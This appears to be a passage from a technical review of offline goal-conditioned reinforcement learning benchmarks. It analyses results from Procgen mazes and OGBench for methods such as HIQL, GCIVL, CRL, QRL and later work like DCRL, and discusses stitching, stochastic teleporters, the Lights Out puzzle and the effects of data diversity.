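Copying probably does so badly, even though an oracle made the recordings, because each walk is optimal only for the goal the oracle was heading for at the time. Suppose the mouse turns left at a junction, walks to a goal at a dead end, comes back and goes right to its next goal. Relabelling the walk with that second goal makes the first left turn an example of how to reach a place on the right. A walk of 1,000 steps passes through many goals, so there may be many such examples.

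A value function can correct this by ordinary stitching, because it learns that the right-hand branch is closer to the goal and gives less weight to the left turn. HGCBC has no value function, and its subgoals come from the same roundabout walks, which would explain why the second level didn't help here as it did in AntMaze.

The rule for choosing actions may have lowered the copying scores further. Park and colleagues' policies took their most probable action 95% of the time and a random action otherwise. Keshari found that policies in Heist scored 2.88 on new levels when they sampled actions in proportion to their probabilities, but 0.45 when they always took the most probable one. A policy trained on conflicting examples at a junction might walk back and forth indefinitely if it always took the most probable action, whereas sampling would eventually get it past the junction. Park and colleagues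 did not compare the two rules.

### HIQL's advantage in new mazes

After training on 500 levels, HIQL led GCIVL by 10 points in the training mazes and 15 in new ones. After training on 1,000, it led by 9 and 18. Park and colleagues suggest that HIQL's high-level policy generalises better because it can use the general direction of the goal and ignore the detailed layout. HIQL is probably the better method in new mazes, where its lead is about 2.5 standard errors with either dataset. But there is only weak evidence that its lead is larger there than in the training mazes, because the increase is no more than about one standard error.

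The explanation also doesn't fully fit the settings. Subgoals are 25 or 50 steps ahead in most of the other benchmarks in *HIQL*, but only three steps ahead in these mazes. The high-level policy therefore picks a nearby spot in the corridor, and that choice still depends on the layout around the mouse.

Policies reach the goal less often in new mazes than in training mazes, but they choose the correct move about as often. Park and colleagues compared each policy's moves with the oracle's. HIQL chose the correct move 66.6% of the time in training mazes and 68.0% in new ones, and GCIVL 61.9% and 60.3%. Success may depend on a few decisive junctions. Because these make up a small share of all positions, a policy could make more mistakes at them in new mazes with little change in its overall accuracy.

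### More levels or more data

Park and colleagues' larger dataset has twice as many levels as the smaller one and, because each level contributes 1,000 steps, twice as much data. Either difference could have caused the improvement. The number of training updates stayed the same, so training used each recorded step about 128 times with the larger dataset and 256 times with the smaller one. Less repetition could itself reduce memorisation. A cleaner comparison would keep the total at 500,000 steps by recording 500 in each of 1,000 levels.

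Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two factors, though not for goal-reaching. For each of the 16 Procgen games, they trained an expert with PPO for 25 million steps, recorded it playing, and trained offline methods on the recordings. Their standard setup has 200 levels for training, 50 for tuning and 100 for testing. In one experiment they raised the number of levels and kept the data at a million steps. In another they kept 200 levels and recorded more steps:

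| | Training levels | Total steps | Steps per level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More levels | 200 to 100,000 | 1 million | 5,000 falling to 10 | Test scores rose significantly, training scores hardly changed and the gap shrank |
| More data | 200 | 1 to 10 million | 5,000 rising to 50,000 | Both scores rose slightly and the gap stayed about the same |
| Park and colleagues' mazes | 500 and 1,000 | 0.5 and 1 million | 1,000 | Both scores rose for methods that learn values, the test scores more |

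Mediratta and colleagues conclude that increasing the variety of the data improves generalisation more than increasing its quantity. The extra levels therefore probably improved the test scores in Park and colleagues' mazes more than the extra steps did.

The inference has some weaknesses. Mediratta and colleagues trained a new expert for each number of levels, so the recorded behaviour changed along with the variety, and an expert that has practised on more levels may play in a way that is easier to generalise from. Their smallest dataset had 5,000 steps per level, while Park and colleagues recorded only 1,000. That may leave some corridors of a large maze unvisited, so extra steps could help more in that dataset. Mediratta and colleagues' results are also averages over 16 games, most of which are not mazes.

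Their main comparison seems to contradict *HIQL*, where imitation methods did by far the worst in the mazes. Behavioural cloning did better on new levels than every offline reinforcement-learning method they tried, including implicit Q-learning. It still came first when they mixed the expert's recordings with those of a policy half as good.

The difference in goals could account for much of this. In the ordinary Maze game, the cheese is visible in the image and the expert is always trying to reach it, so the recorded action is usually right for the goal. Behavioural cloning needs no relabelling there, so it doesn't copy actions that relabelling has made misleading. Relabelling could explain why copying failed in *HIQL*, but not why Mediratta and colleagues found that implicit Q-learning struggled even on the levels it had trained on. When they trained and tested on one level with expert data,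 many of their methods reached the maximum score in Maze. The variety of levels therefore made the task hard for those methods.

*Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions* (2021) tested offline methods on a version of all 16 Procgen games before Mediratta and colleagues introduced what they call the first benchmark for generalisation in offline learning.

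### Later work on offline generalisation

Some researchers have since tried to add variety to the training data without recording more levels. In *Synthetic Data Is Sufficient for Zero-Shot Visual Generalization from Offline Data*, Güzel and colleagues alter the recorded images, then use a diffusion model to generate more data in compressed form. They report a significantly smaller gap on Procgen without changing the learning algorithm.

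*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) presents a method that trains a policy inside a learned simulator and picks the most informative situations for it to practise. The method outperformed existing offline algorithms on new levels of seven games, including Maze. The paper also reports that behavioural cloning scored 4.03 out of 10 in new mazes, little or no better than the 4 or 5 scored by Cobbe and colleagues' blind policy.

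Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, examine what kind of variety helps when the test settings are transformed copies of the training settings. Their example is a two-jointed arm whose shoulder sits at one of four points on a circle in training and anywhere on the circle in testing. Many offline methods are pessimistic, meaning they deliberately underestimate the value of actions missing from the data. Weltevrede and colleagues prove, for idealised and infinitely wide networks, that even extreme pessimism need not harm generalisation if it is the same in every copy. Much milder pessimism can ruin generalisation if it differs between copies. Experiments with ordinary networks on the arm agreed with the theory.

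In offline learning, the data's coverage determines where a method is pessimistic, so adding levels may help less if the recordings cover some levels much more thoroughly than others. Park and colleagues' data could have this problem, because 1,000 steps cover most of a small maze and much less of a large one. Nobody has tested whether this uneven coverage affects the scores.

### Other limits

The recordings contain only optimal walks, so the benchmark cannot test how a method copes with a demonstrator who makes mistakes. The mouse walks both ways along many corridors because it has to return from dead ends, and this gives a value function some alternatives to compare. But an oracle never walks into a wall, while the 2022 dataset includes those mistakes because it contains all four moves from every position.

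Movement is also much easier than in AntMaze, because the mouse only picks one of four directions. When Park and colleagues removed the actions from three quarters of the recordings, as they did in Kitchen and CALVIN, HIQL's low-level policy had only about 125 mazes to learn from. HIQL still scored 65.5 in new mazes, compared with 64.5 with all the actions. The difficulty lies almost entirely in reading the image and choosing the route. The environment is also deterministic, which favours HIQL and GCIVL because they overestimate values when outcomes are random.

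HIQL's test score with 1,000 levels has a standard deviation of 17.9 across eight runs, and drawing only 50 mazes for each evaluation adds sampling error. HIQL leads GC-POR by 8.4 points on that test, which is only 1.2 standard errors.

Park and colleagues published their code, but their paper does not mention a download for the maze recordings. Other researchers could make equivalent data, since the level numbers are known and the best routes are easy to compute. Mediratta and colleagues released their own datasets. The simulator is still available, but its page, *Procgen Benchmark*, lists it as in maintenance, with only bug fixes and minor updates expected.

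There is little sign that anyone has reused the goal-reaching mazes. Wizwand's *Procgen Maze* lists five results for each of the two tests with 1,000 levels. These probably all come from Park and colleagues' paper, which compared five methods and reported the same best scores, 87 and 78.2, for HIQL. *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (2024) uses the goal-reaching versions of AntMaze and Kitchen but not the mazes. More recent papers, such as *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), report results on OGBench, which has no Procgen mazes.

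## OGBench: several goals and purpose-built datasets

Park and colleagues designed OGBench for goal-conditioned policies. Fu and colleagues had designed AntMaze and Kitchen for methods that learn one task, and researchers later used both to test goal-reaching. Each OGBench task has five goals, and its datasets test different abilities, such as joining short recordings or acting when outcomes are partly random.

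### Eight environments, five goals each

Four of the eight environment types involve movement. In three of these, a point, a four-legged ant or a humanoid crosses a maze, and in the fourth, the ant dribbles a ball to a target. In another three types, a robot arm arranges cubes, operates household objects or presses the buttons of a puzzle. In the last, Powderworld, the policy has to draw a given picture using brushes for elements such as sand and fire, which then fall, spread or burn partly at random. In most environments, the policy can receive either a list of numbers or a 64 × 64 image. There are 85 datasets, counting each layout, type of observation and kind of recording separately.

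A policy attempts each of its five goals 50 times at each of three late points in training, for a total of 750 attempts per training run. If the true success rate is 87%, the standard error from chance alone is about 1.2 points over 750 attempts, compared with nearly five points over the 50 episodes used in *HIQL*.

The goal is another complete state of the simulator, so testers don't have to combine target coordinates with an unrelated body posture, as they did for AntMaze, Kitchen and CALVIN. Researchers can also use a reduced version of the goal that contains only what counts towards success, such as the ant's x and y coordinates or the positions of the cubes. A method that does much better with the reduced goal probably has trouble representing goals rather than reaching them. Park and colleagues published no scores for this version.

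OGBench also adjusted the difficulty, aiming for at least one version of each type of task on which the best existing method succeeded 20 to 30% of the time. Such a score shows that the data is good enough to solve the task and leaves room for better methods.

### Why the data is synthetic

Scripts and trained controllers produced all the recordings, and the OGBench repository contains the exact commands for regenerating them. Park and colleagues chose synthetic data over human recordings because fixed human data doesn't always separate good methods from bad ones, and because researchers can change one property of a synthetic dataset while holding the rest constant. Nobody has tested whether the diversity of CALVIN's recordings causes the low scores on that benchmark, but a researcher could run that kind of test in OGBench by editing a script.

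As precedent, Park and colleagues note that several influential methods, including PPO and CQL, began in simulators, and that studies of language models on artificial text have produced findings that carried over to real text. Small laboratories can also take part, because training one policy on numerical observations takes two to five hours on a single graphics card.

The precedents show that ideas developed in simulation can transfer, but not that a ranking of methods on scripted data would hold on a real robot, and OGBench includes no real robot to check this. Park and colleagues acknowledge giving up some realism. For example, they made the robot arm transparent in the image versions so that it never hides an object. They also note that the physics is the same in training and testing, and that no task tests whether a policy can recognise entirely new objects.

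### Navigate and stitch

The medium and large mazes have the same layouts as D4RL's, and the giant maze is twice the size of the large one. As in D4RL, a trained walking policy follows waypoints from a planner. Park and colleagues recorded two main kinds of data in these mazes, along with a third, called explore, that consists of noisy random wandering:

- **Navigate:** The ant walks to one random goal after another. There are 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps, or 500 of 2,000 steps in the giant maze.
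- **Stitch:** The ant makes short trips, so that no trajectory spans more than four maze cells. There are 5,000 trajectories of 200 steps. To complete a test journey, a policy may have to join up to eight of them.

Both datasets contain a million steps, so comparing them comes close to a controlled test of goal stitching. These are the success rates for the ant:

| Maze and data | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
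|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, navigate | 29 | 72 | 71 | 88 | 95 | 96 |
| Medium, stitch | 45 | 44 | 29 | 59 | 53 | 94 |
| Large, navigate | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Large, stitch | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Giant, navigate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| Giant, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the large maze, CRL falls from 83 to 11. This is expected, because CRL learns which states followed each action in the same recording, and the ant never reaches a distant goal in the stitch recordings. HIQL falls only from 91 to 67. Park and colleagues conclude that methods that estimate the optimal value stitch better than methods that evaluate the recorded behaviour.

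The other columns complicate this. QRL and GCIQL also estimate the optimal value, yet QRL falls from 75 to 18 and GCIQL from 34 to 7. GCIVL stays near 17, but this doesn't mean that it stitches well. The scores for each goal in the large maze, after training on stitch data, show why:

| Method | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| GCIVL | 23 | 0 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
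| GCIQL | 0 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| QRL | 7 | 10 | 73 | 1 | 1 |
| CRL | 1 | 4 | 43 | 5 | 1 |
| HIQL | 85 | 24 | 94 | 70 | 60 |

Every method does best on the third goal. On the other four, HIQL averages 60 and no other method averages more than 6. GCIVL also failed at most of these goals after training on navigate data, so its scores could not fall much without the long recordings.

GCIVL and HIQL fit their value functions with the same kind of loss. Since HIQL can use such values to reach distant goals, GCIVL's main difficulty is probably turning them into good actions, the problem HIQL's subgoals address. The large ant maze therefore tests acting over long distances as well as stitching.

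The point mazes separate the two better, because a point needs no skill to move. On the same two datasets, QRL falls from 86 to 84 in the large point maze and from 68 to 50 in the giant one, where every other method scores 0 on stitch data. CRL falls from 39 to 0 in the large maze and from 27 to 0 in the giant one. So QRL can stitch when movement is easy, and CRL fails even then, which supports Park and colleagues' conclusion more directly than the ant results do. That conclusion doesn't explain all the results, though, because HIQL also falls, from 58 to 13 in the large maze and from 46 to 0 in the giant one. Park and colleagues list the difficulty of the point mazes, and QRL's unusual success in them, as open questions.

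Training also differed between the two datasets. The value-learning methods trained their policies only on goals from later in the same trajectory when using navigate data, but half of the goals were random states from the whole dataset when using stitch data. Park and colleagues generally found that goals from the same trajectory worked better, but made an exception for stitch data. Without that change, the falls would probably have been larger.

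### The giant maze

HIQL scores lower when it is trained on the short recordings in the stitch datasets than on the long ones in the navigate datasets. The gap is 2 points in the medium maze, 24 in the large maze and 63 in the giant maze, where its score drops from 65 to 2. Short recordings therefore hurt HIQL more when the goal is farther away.

Part of the reason may lie in the value function. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor γ, a state d steps from the goal has the value

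V = −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ).

Park and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in the giant maze and set HIQL's subgoals 25 steps ahead. When the goal is 100 steps away, 25 steps of progress raise the value by about 16. When it is 1,000 steps away, roughly the length of the longest ant journey, the same progress raises the value by only 0.18. A small error in the value function can then make a subgoal in the wrong direction look better than one in the right direction.

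Distance alone can't explain the collapse, because HIQL used the same discount factor with navigate data and still scored 65. With stitch data, the value estimates must also pass through a chain of recordings, and each link can add error. A weak signal combined with a long chain may plausibly explain the collapse, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

### Where copying improves on stitch data

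With short recordings, GCBC's score rises from 29 to 45 for the ant in the medium maze, a difference of nearly four standard errors, and from 8 to 29 for the humanoid in the same maze. This is unexpected, because GCBC only copies the recorded actions, so short recordings should hurt its score the most.

A likely reason is that navigate trajectories contain detours, which relabelling turns into misleading examples, as in the Procgen mazes. Stitch trajectories are short and directed, so their relabelled examples are better. For GCBC in the medium maze, this seems to outweigh the loss of complete journeys.

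The gain is uneven. GCBC's score rises from 35 to 70 on the first goal, from 21 to 65 on the second and from 37 to 70 on the fifth, but falls from 28 to 1 on the fourth. So a copying method usually reaches three of the five goals, even though the dataset was meant to make stitching necessary. Accidental regularities like those Ghugare and colleagues found may help, and so may the neural network's ability to generalise.

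Copying recorded actions works even better when the agent observes images. In the medium ant maze, GCBC's score rises from 11 on navigate data to 67 on stitch data. In the large maze, it rises from 4 to 24, close to HIQL's 28 and well above CRL's 11. A moderate score on stitch data is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned to combine values from different recordings.

### Random teleporters

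Another maze, the same size as the large one, tests how well methods handle randomness. It contains black holes that send the ant to one of three white holes, chosen at random. One of the white holes is in a dead end.

A hypothetical example shows how a method can misjudge this risk. Suppose two of the three exits have a value of −10 and the ant can never leave the third. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing one point at every step forever gives the third exit a value of −100. If the exits are equally likely, entering the black hole has a value of −40, their average. If walking round it has a value of −35, that is the better choice.

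GCIVL uses an expectile of 0.9 instead of the average, so it values the black hole at about −15. HIQL uses an expectile of 0.7 and values it at about −26. Both would choose the black hole. QRL makes a similar mistake for a different reason. It sets the distance across every recorded transition to one step, so each exit looks one step away, as if the ant could choose among them. Park and colleagues call this an optimistic bias and say that it makes HIQL and QRL perform poorly in the teleporter maze. They note that CRL is more robust, probably because it learns from how the recorded journeys turned out.

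These are the scores on navigate data:

| Maze | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, teleporters | 26 | 39 | 35 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| Point, large | 29 | 45 | 34 | 86 | 39 | 58 |
| Point, teleporters | 25 | 45 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 18 |

The explanation fits QRL well, especially in the point maze, where its score falls from 86 to 4. HIQL also loses more than CRL in both pairs of mazes. GCIVL's results are harder to explain. It has the same bias as HIQL, and its higher expectile should make it more optimistic, but it has the best score in the point maze with teleporters. With the ant, it does better in the teleporter maze than in the large one. GCIQL avoids the bias by averaging over outcomes, yet it never beats GCIVL in the teleporter mazes.

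The two mazes also have different layouts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chance. A cleaner test would keep the teleporter maze and make each black hole always lead to the same exit.

CRL leads with the ant largely because of one goal, which it reaches in 92% of attempts. No method reaches any of the other four goals more than half the time.

### Cubes and household objects

The three robot-arm environments use what Park and colleagues call play data. A script, not a person, generated this data, with random noise that drifts gradually instead of changing independently at each step. Like D4RL's maze planner, the script follows a plan that the recorded state doesn't show.

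In the cube tasks, the script repeatedly picks up a random cube and puts it somewhere else or on top of another cube. At test time, the arm must put one to four cubes into a particular arrangement, which may require stacking them or swapping their places. To swap two cubes, the arm must first put one aside, which doesn't immediately bring it closer to the goal.

The scene environment has a cube, a drawer, a window and two buttons that lock and unlock the drawer and the window. In one test, the arm must unlock the drawer, open it, put the cube inside and close it. The longest test requires eight such actions. The script that generates the data interacts with the objects at random, so the policy has to determine the order of actions itself.

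| Task | Steps of data | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 1 million | 6 | 53 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Two cubes | 1 million | 1 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Three cubes | 3 million | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Four cubes | 5 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scene | 1 million | 5 | 42 | 51 | 5 | 19 | 38 |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3 | 1 million | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
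| Puzzle, 4 × 4 | 1 million | 0 | 13 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 5 | 3 million | 0 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 | 5 million | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

GCIQL leads in most of these tasks, while HIQL and CRL, the best methods in the ant mazes, do much worse. In the scene environment, GCIQL's success rate varies widely by goal, which its average doesn't show. It reaches the first three goals in 72 to 93% of attempts but the last two in only 8% and 1%, whereas HIQL reaches those two in 55% and 20%.

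The ranking changes again when the policy sees images. HIQL scores 89 with one cube and 73 in the smallest puzzle, compared with 15 and 12 when the policy receives lists of numbers instead. Park and colleagues suspect this is because the low-level policy's training also helps shape HIQL's compact subgoal code only in the image versions.

### The button puzzle

The puzzle is a physical version of the game Lights Out. Pressing a button toggles its light and those of the adjacent buttons, and the arm has to produce a given pattern of lights. The script that recorded the data pressed buttons in random order.

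A row of three buttons shows why this is difficult. Pressing the first button switches lights 1 and 2, and pressing the second switches all three. To change only light 3, the arm must press the first and second buttons but not the third, even though the first press leaves more lights in the wrong state than before.

Pressing a button twice has no effect, and the order of presses doesn't matter, so a solution is just a set of buttons. It can be written as

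Ax = b (mod 2),

where x marks the buttons to press, b marks the lights to change, and A records which lights each button switches. In the 3 × 3, 4 × 5 and 4 × 6 puzzles, every pattern has exactly one solution. In the 4 × 4 puzzle, some patterns are impossible, so Park and colleagues made sure that their test goals were not among them. The hardest patterns need 9 presses in the 3 × 3 puzzle, 7 in the 4 × 4, 20 in the 4 × 5 and all 24 in the 4 × 6, and each puzzle includes at least one such goal.

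The largest puzzle has 24 lights and therefore 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible patterns. Its dataset has five million steps. Park and colleagues estimate that the longest puzzle task takes at least 800 steps, or about 33 steps per press. At that rate, the dataset contains about 150,000 presses and at most 1% of the patterns. A policy therefore has to learn what each button does and apply this to patterns that aren't in the dataset. Park and colleagues call this combinatorial generalisation.

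The smallest puzzle hardly tests this ability. It has only 512 patterns, and by the same estimate its dataset contains about 30,000 presses, or nearly 60 per pattern. GCIQL's score of 95 on this puzzle could come from a value function trained on every pattern many times.

In the 4 × 5 puzzle, GCIQL reaches one goal in 71% of attempts and never reaches the other four. Its 14% average therefore comes entirely from that one goal, not from occasional success on hard patterns.

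### Tasks solved since release

In 2024, Park and colleagues listed several tasks on which no method achieved more than a trivial score. They included the humanoid in the giant maze, the three-cube task, the 4 × 5 puzzle and the hardest version of Powderworld. By September 2026, methods could solve most of the first three, but with much more data. The later scores below come from *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*:

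| Task | Best score at release | Data at release | Best score in 2026 | Data in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 12 (HIQL) | 4 million | 93 (DCRL) | 1 billion |
| Puzzle, 4 × 5 | 14 (GCIQL) | 3 million | 100 (DCRL) | 1 billion |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 | 12 (GCIQL) | 5 million | 87 (DCRL) | 1 billion |
| Three cubes | 4 (CRL) | 3 million | 71 (DCRL) | 100 million |
| Four cubes | 0 | 5 million | 74 (SHARSA) | 100 million |
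| Eight cubes | Added later | None | 15 (SHARSA) | 1 billion |

SHARSA is a hierarchical method. DCRL, which also had the highest score in the 2026 CALVIN results, has a single policy and a new way of learning values. It represents a goal d steps away by the value γᵈ. If a recording goes from s through w to g, the two distances add up and the values multiply:

V(s,g) = V(s,w) · V(w,g).

DCRL repeatedly halves a section of a recording until it reaches single steps. It learns the values of the shortest pieces first and uses them to calculate the values of longer ones. A second objective combines the next n steps with the estimated value from there to a goal. That goal may come from another recording, which lets DCRL stitch recordings together.

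The method shortens the chain of estimates that each rely on another estimate. For a journey of 3,000 steps, the chain is 2,999 estimates long in ordinary temporal-difference learning. Looking 100 steps ahead cuts this to 29, and DCRL with the same look-ahead cuts it to 5. The order of learning also matters, as DCRL's score in the giant maze fell from 93 to 18 when it was trained on the longest pieces first.

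More data also made a large difference on some tasks. The same paper tested four of the original methods on the larger datasets, listing GCIQL as IQL:

| Task | GCIQL, before and after | QRL, before and after | CRL, before and after | HIQL, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0, 3 | 1, 3 | 3, 62 | 12, 25 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 5 | 14, 20 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 12 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 | 12, 17 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 3, 4 |
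| Four cubes | 0, 41 | 0, 0 | 0, 22 | 0, 62 |

With four cubes, GCIQL, CRL and HIQL all improved substantially, but QRL still scored 0. HIQL went from 0 to 62 with 20 times as much data. In the puzzles, 200 to 333 times as much data hardly helped. GCIQL always reached one of the five goals in the 4 × 5 puzzle but never reached the other four. Methods that look further ahead did much better there. TD-n, for example, scored 92.

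The later tests also used the reduced goals, such as two coordinates for the humanoid, which may explain some of the improvement, so the comparison is not exact. CRL's average score of 62 in the giant maze has a standard deviation of 42 over four runs, which would fit three good runs and one complete failure.

The larger datasets also change what the puzzles test. At about 33 steps per press, a billion steps contain about 30 million presses. The 4 × 5 puzzle has about a million patterns, so each would appear about 30 times if the presses were spread evenly. The policy still has to get from starting patterns to goals that no single recording connects, but it rarely encounters a pattern that is missing from the data. A score of 100 on this dataset is therefore strong evidence of planning over a long distance, but weaker evidence of combinatorial generalisation.

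Park and colleagues believed the original datasets were large enough to solve these tasks, judging by how much data the easier versions needed. The 2026 results don't settle whether they were right.

The cube tasks show that length isn't the only difficulty. DCRL scored 37 with four cubes, half SHARSA's score, although the task is shorter than the humanoid's journey through the giant maze. With eight cubes, SHARSA reached one goal in 74% of attempts and almost never reached the other four. *Recursive Value Learning* doesn't report scores for Powderworld or for the ant in the giant maze with stitch data, where HIQL scored 2. DCRL assumes that actions have predictable results, so it doesn't solve the problem of the teleporters.

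### Five goals and one default goal

Five goals are far better than one, but they are still a small sample. HIQL averages 49 with the humanoid in the large maze, with scores of 67, 2, 88, 42 and 47 on the five goals. If these goals were a random sample from the maze, their average would estimate success across all goals with a standard error of about 14 points. The standard deviation between training runs is only 4. More attempts at the same five goals would not reduce this uncertainty. The goals are also fixed and public, so a researcher can tune a method to them, deliberately or not.

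Many papers from 2026 don't use OGBench's goal-reaching test. OGBench also has a single-task version for ordinary offline methods, which fixes one goal and adds a reward to the data. There are 410 such tasks, five for each of the 82 datasets outside Powderworld. The reward is minus the number of unfinished subtasks, so in the largest puzzle it ranges from −24 to 0. This gives a method information about partial progress that the goal-reaching version doesn't provide.

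*Flow Matching with Injected Noise for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 35 of these tasks, all five goals in each of seven environments, and adds training in the simulator. *GoldenStart* uses only the default task in each environment, which Park and colleagues consider the most representative. They suggested using default tasks to save computing time or to tune a method before testing it on the other four goals.

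Other papers stay closer to the original purpose. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) keeps the goal-reaching test and the supplied datasets. *HDFlow* (2026) tests planning on 14 image-based tasks, but trains on successful and failed episodes generated for the paper.

A default goal can be a poor guide to the other four. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports its method's scores for all five goals:

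| Environment | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Average | Default goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze | 3.5 | 76.2 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 19.5 | 28.1 | 3.5 (goal 1) |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3 | 96.2 | 77.5 | 39.0 | 93.0 | 0.8 | 61.3 | 93.0 (goal 4) |

The method's score on the default goal is about 25 points below its average in the maze and about 32 points above it in the puzzle. Using only the default goal can also distort comparisons between methods. In the giant maze, one of the older methods in the same results scores 27 on the default goal and averages 26.2 over all five goals. It appears far better than the new method on the default goal, but the new method's average is two points higher.

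## Why methods fail on highly diverse data

Park and colleagues attribute the low scores on CALVIN to the diversity of its recordings, even though broad coverage should help an offline method, which can compare only the actions in its data. Researchers have varied the data directly in OGBench and in simulated bodies that run, walk and stand, and their results suggest several separate causes.

### Four kinds of diversity

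A dataset can be diverse in its tasks, its routes, its actions or its sources:

| What varies | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | CALVIN's 34 subtasks, in any order | Scores are low, but the cause is uncertain |
| Starts and destinations | D4RL's diverse AntMaze data | Little or none |
| Actions | OGBench's explore and noisy datasets | Anything from a large gain to total failure |
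| Sources | Recordings pooled from controllers trained for different purposes | Large losses with small networks |

In AntMaze, methods scored similarly on the play and diverse datasets, so varied endpoints alone seem to do little harm. The ant walks purposefully in both datasets. Methods begin to struggle when the recorded behaviour has no purpose, or has many purposes unrelated to the test.

### Random walks in a maze

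OGBench's explore datasets contain almost nothing but random behaviour. Park and colleagues gave the ant's walking controller a new random direction every 10 steps, and added action noise with five times the standard deviation they used for the navigate data. Each dataset has 10,000 recordings of 500 steps. That makes five million steps, five times as many as in the navigate data. These are the success rates, averaged over eight runs:

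| Maze | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2 | 19 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 37 |
| Large | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Teleporters | 2 | 32 | 7 | 2 | 20 | 34 |

When the ant saw camera images instead of numbers, every method scored 0 in the medium and large mazes.

Together the recordings cover a large area, but the ant doesn't get far from its starting point in any one of them. In 500 steps it receives 50 random commands. After n moves of equal length in random directions, the typical distance from the start is √n moves, so the ant ends up about seven moves away. It could have walked that far in about 70 steps. Walls and noise shorten the distance further. Journeys in the large maze can take about 400 steps, so a policy has to piece each journey together from many recordings.

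Results from the teleporter maze, which is as big as the large maze, support this explanation. Its black holes sometimes carry a wandering ant far away, so a single recording can link distant places. GCIVL, CRL and HIQL all score at least 20 points higher in the teleporter maze than in the large one. However, the layouts differ, and a policy in the teleporter maze can also reach a goal by being teleported closer to it by chance.

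Short trips can't be the whole problem, because HIQL scored 67 in the large maze on stitch data, which also consists of short trips and has a fifth as many steps as the explore data. Each stitch trip heads toward a destination, while the explore recordings wander.

### Copying conflicting actions

GCBC's failure on explore data is the easiest to explain. In Park and colleagues' implementation, the policy is a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted action m(s,g). Apart from a constant, the quantity that training maximises is

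log π(a|s,g) = −½ ‖a − m(s,g)‖².

The best prediction is therefore the average of the recorded actions for that state and goal, and the policy takes this average action when tested. If half the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action leads straight into the obstacle.

In the explore data, the average command points only weakly towards the goal. Suppose relabelling picks a goal the ant reached k commands later, at a distance of D moves. The commands are interchangeable, so each one contributed D/k moves towards the goal on average. Since D is typically about √k, the average first command points towards the goal with only 1/√k of its full strength. For a goal 100 steps later, k is 10 and the strength is 32%. For a goal 400 steps later, it is 16%. GCBC also copies the eight joint movements that carry out each command, not the command itself, and the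 average of joint movements for walking in different directions may not produce a step at all.

A policy that could represent several distinct actions would avoid averaging them, but it would then spread its choices over all of them. If the data came from a random walk, a policy that imitated it perfectly would also move at random.

CRL has a related problem, because it learns the value of the recorded behaviour. In the explore data, a new random command replaces the old one within 10 steps, so a single action hardly affects where the ant is a few hundred steps later. CRL's single step of policy improvement isn't enough when the recorded behaviour is this random.

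The zeros for GCIQL and QRL are harder to explain. The copying term in their training may have held them too close to the random actions, although Park and colleagues had already weakened it for explore data, from 0.3 to 0.01 for GCIQL and from 0.003 to 0.001 for QRL. QRL's failure is especially surprising because it learns distances from single transitions, so roundabout routes in the data shouldn't matter. In theory, good coverage should suit it well, yet it reached 1% of the goals in the medium maze.

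GCIVL and HIQL, the two methods that scored above 0 in the large maze, both use advantage-weighted regression to turn values into actions, while GCIQL, QRL and CRL use DDPG+BC. The policy extraction rule may therefore explain the difference in scores, but GCIVL and HIQL also learn the same kind of value function, so the scores can't separate the two explanations.

Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, checked directly for averaging on data from mixed sources. They trained a simulated cheetah with AWAC, a method that copies actions more strongly the higher their estimated advantage. They then estimated the distribution of actions that AWAC was meant to copy and compared it with the bell curve AWAC had fitted to it. With mixed data, the centre of the bell curve was far from the centre of that distribution.

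When they replaced the bell curve with more flexible distributions, performance collapsed, so they did not blame the bell curve for the poor scores. They suspect that its simple shape keeps the policy from overfitting the data. In Mark and colleagues' CALVIN experiment, by contrast, a policy that could represent several actions scored much higher. Conflicting actions clearly distort what a simple policy learns, but making the policy more flexible does not reliably fix this.

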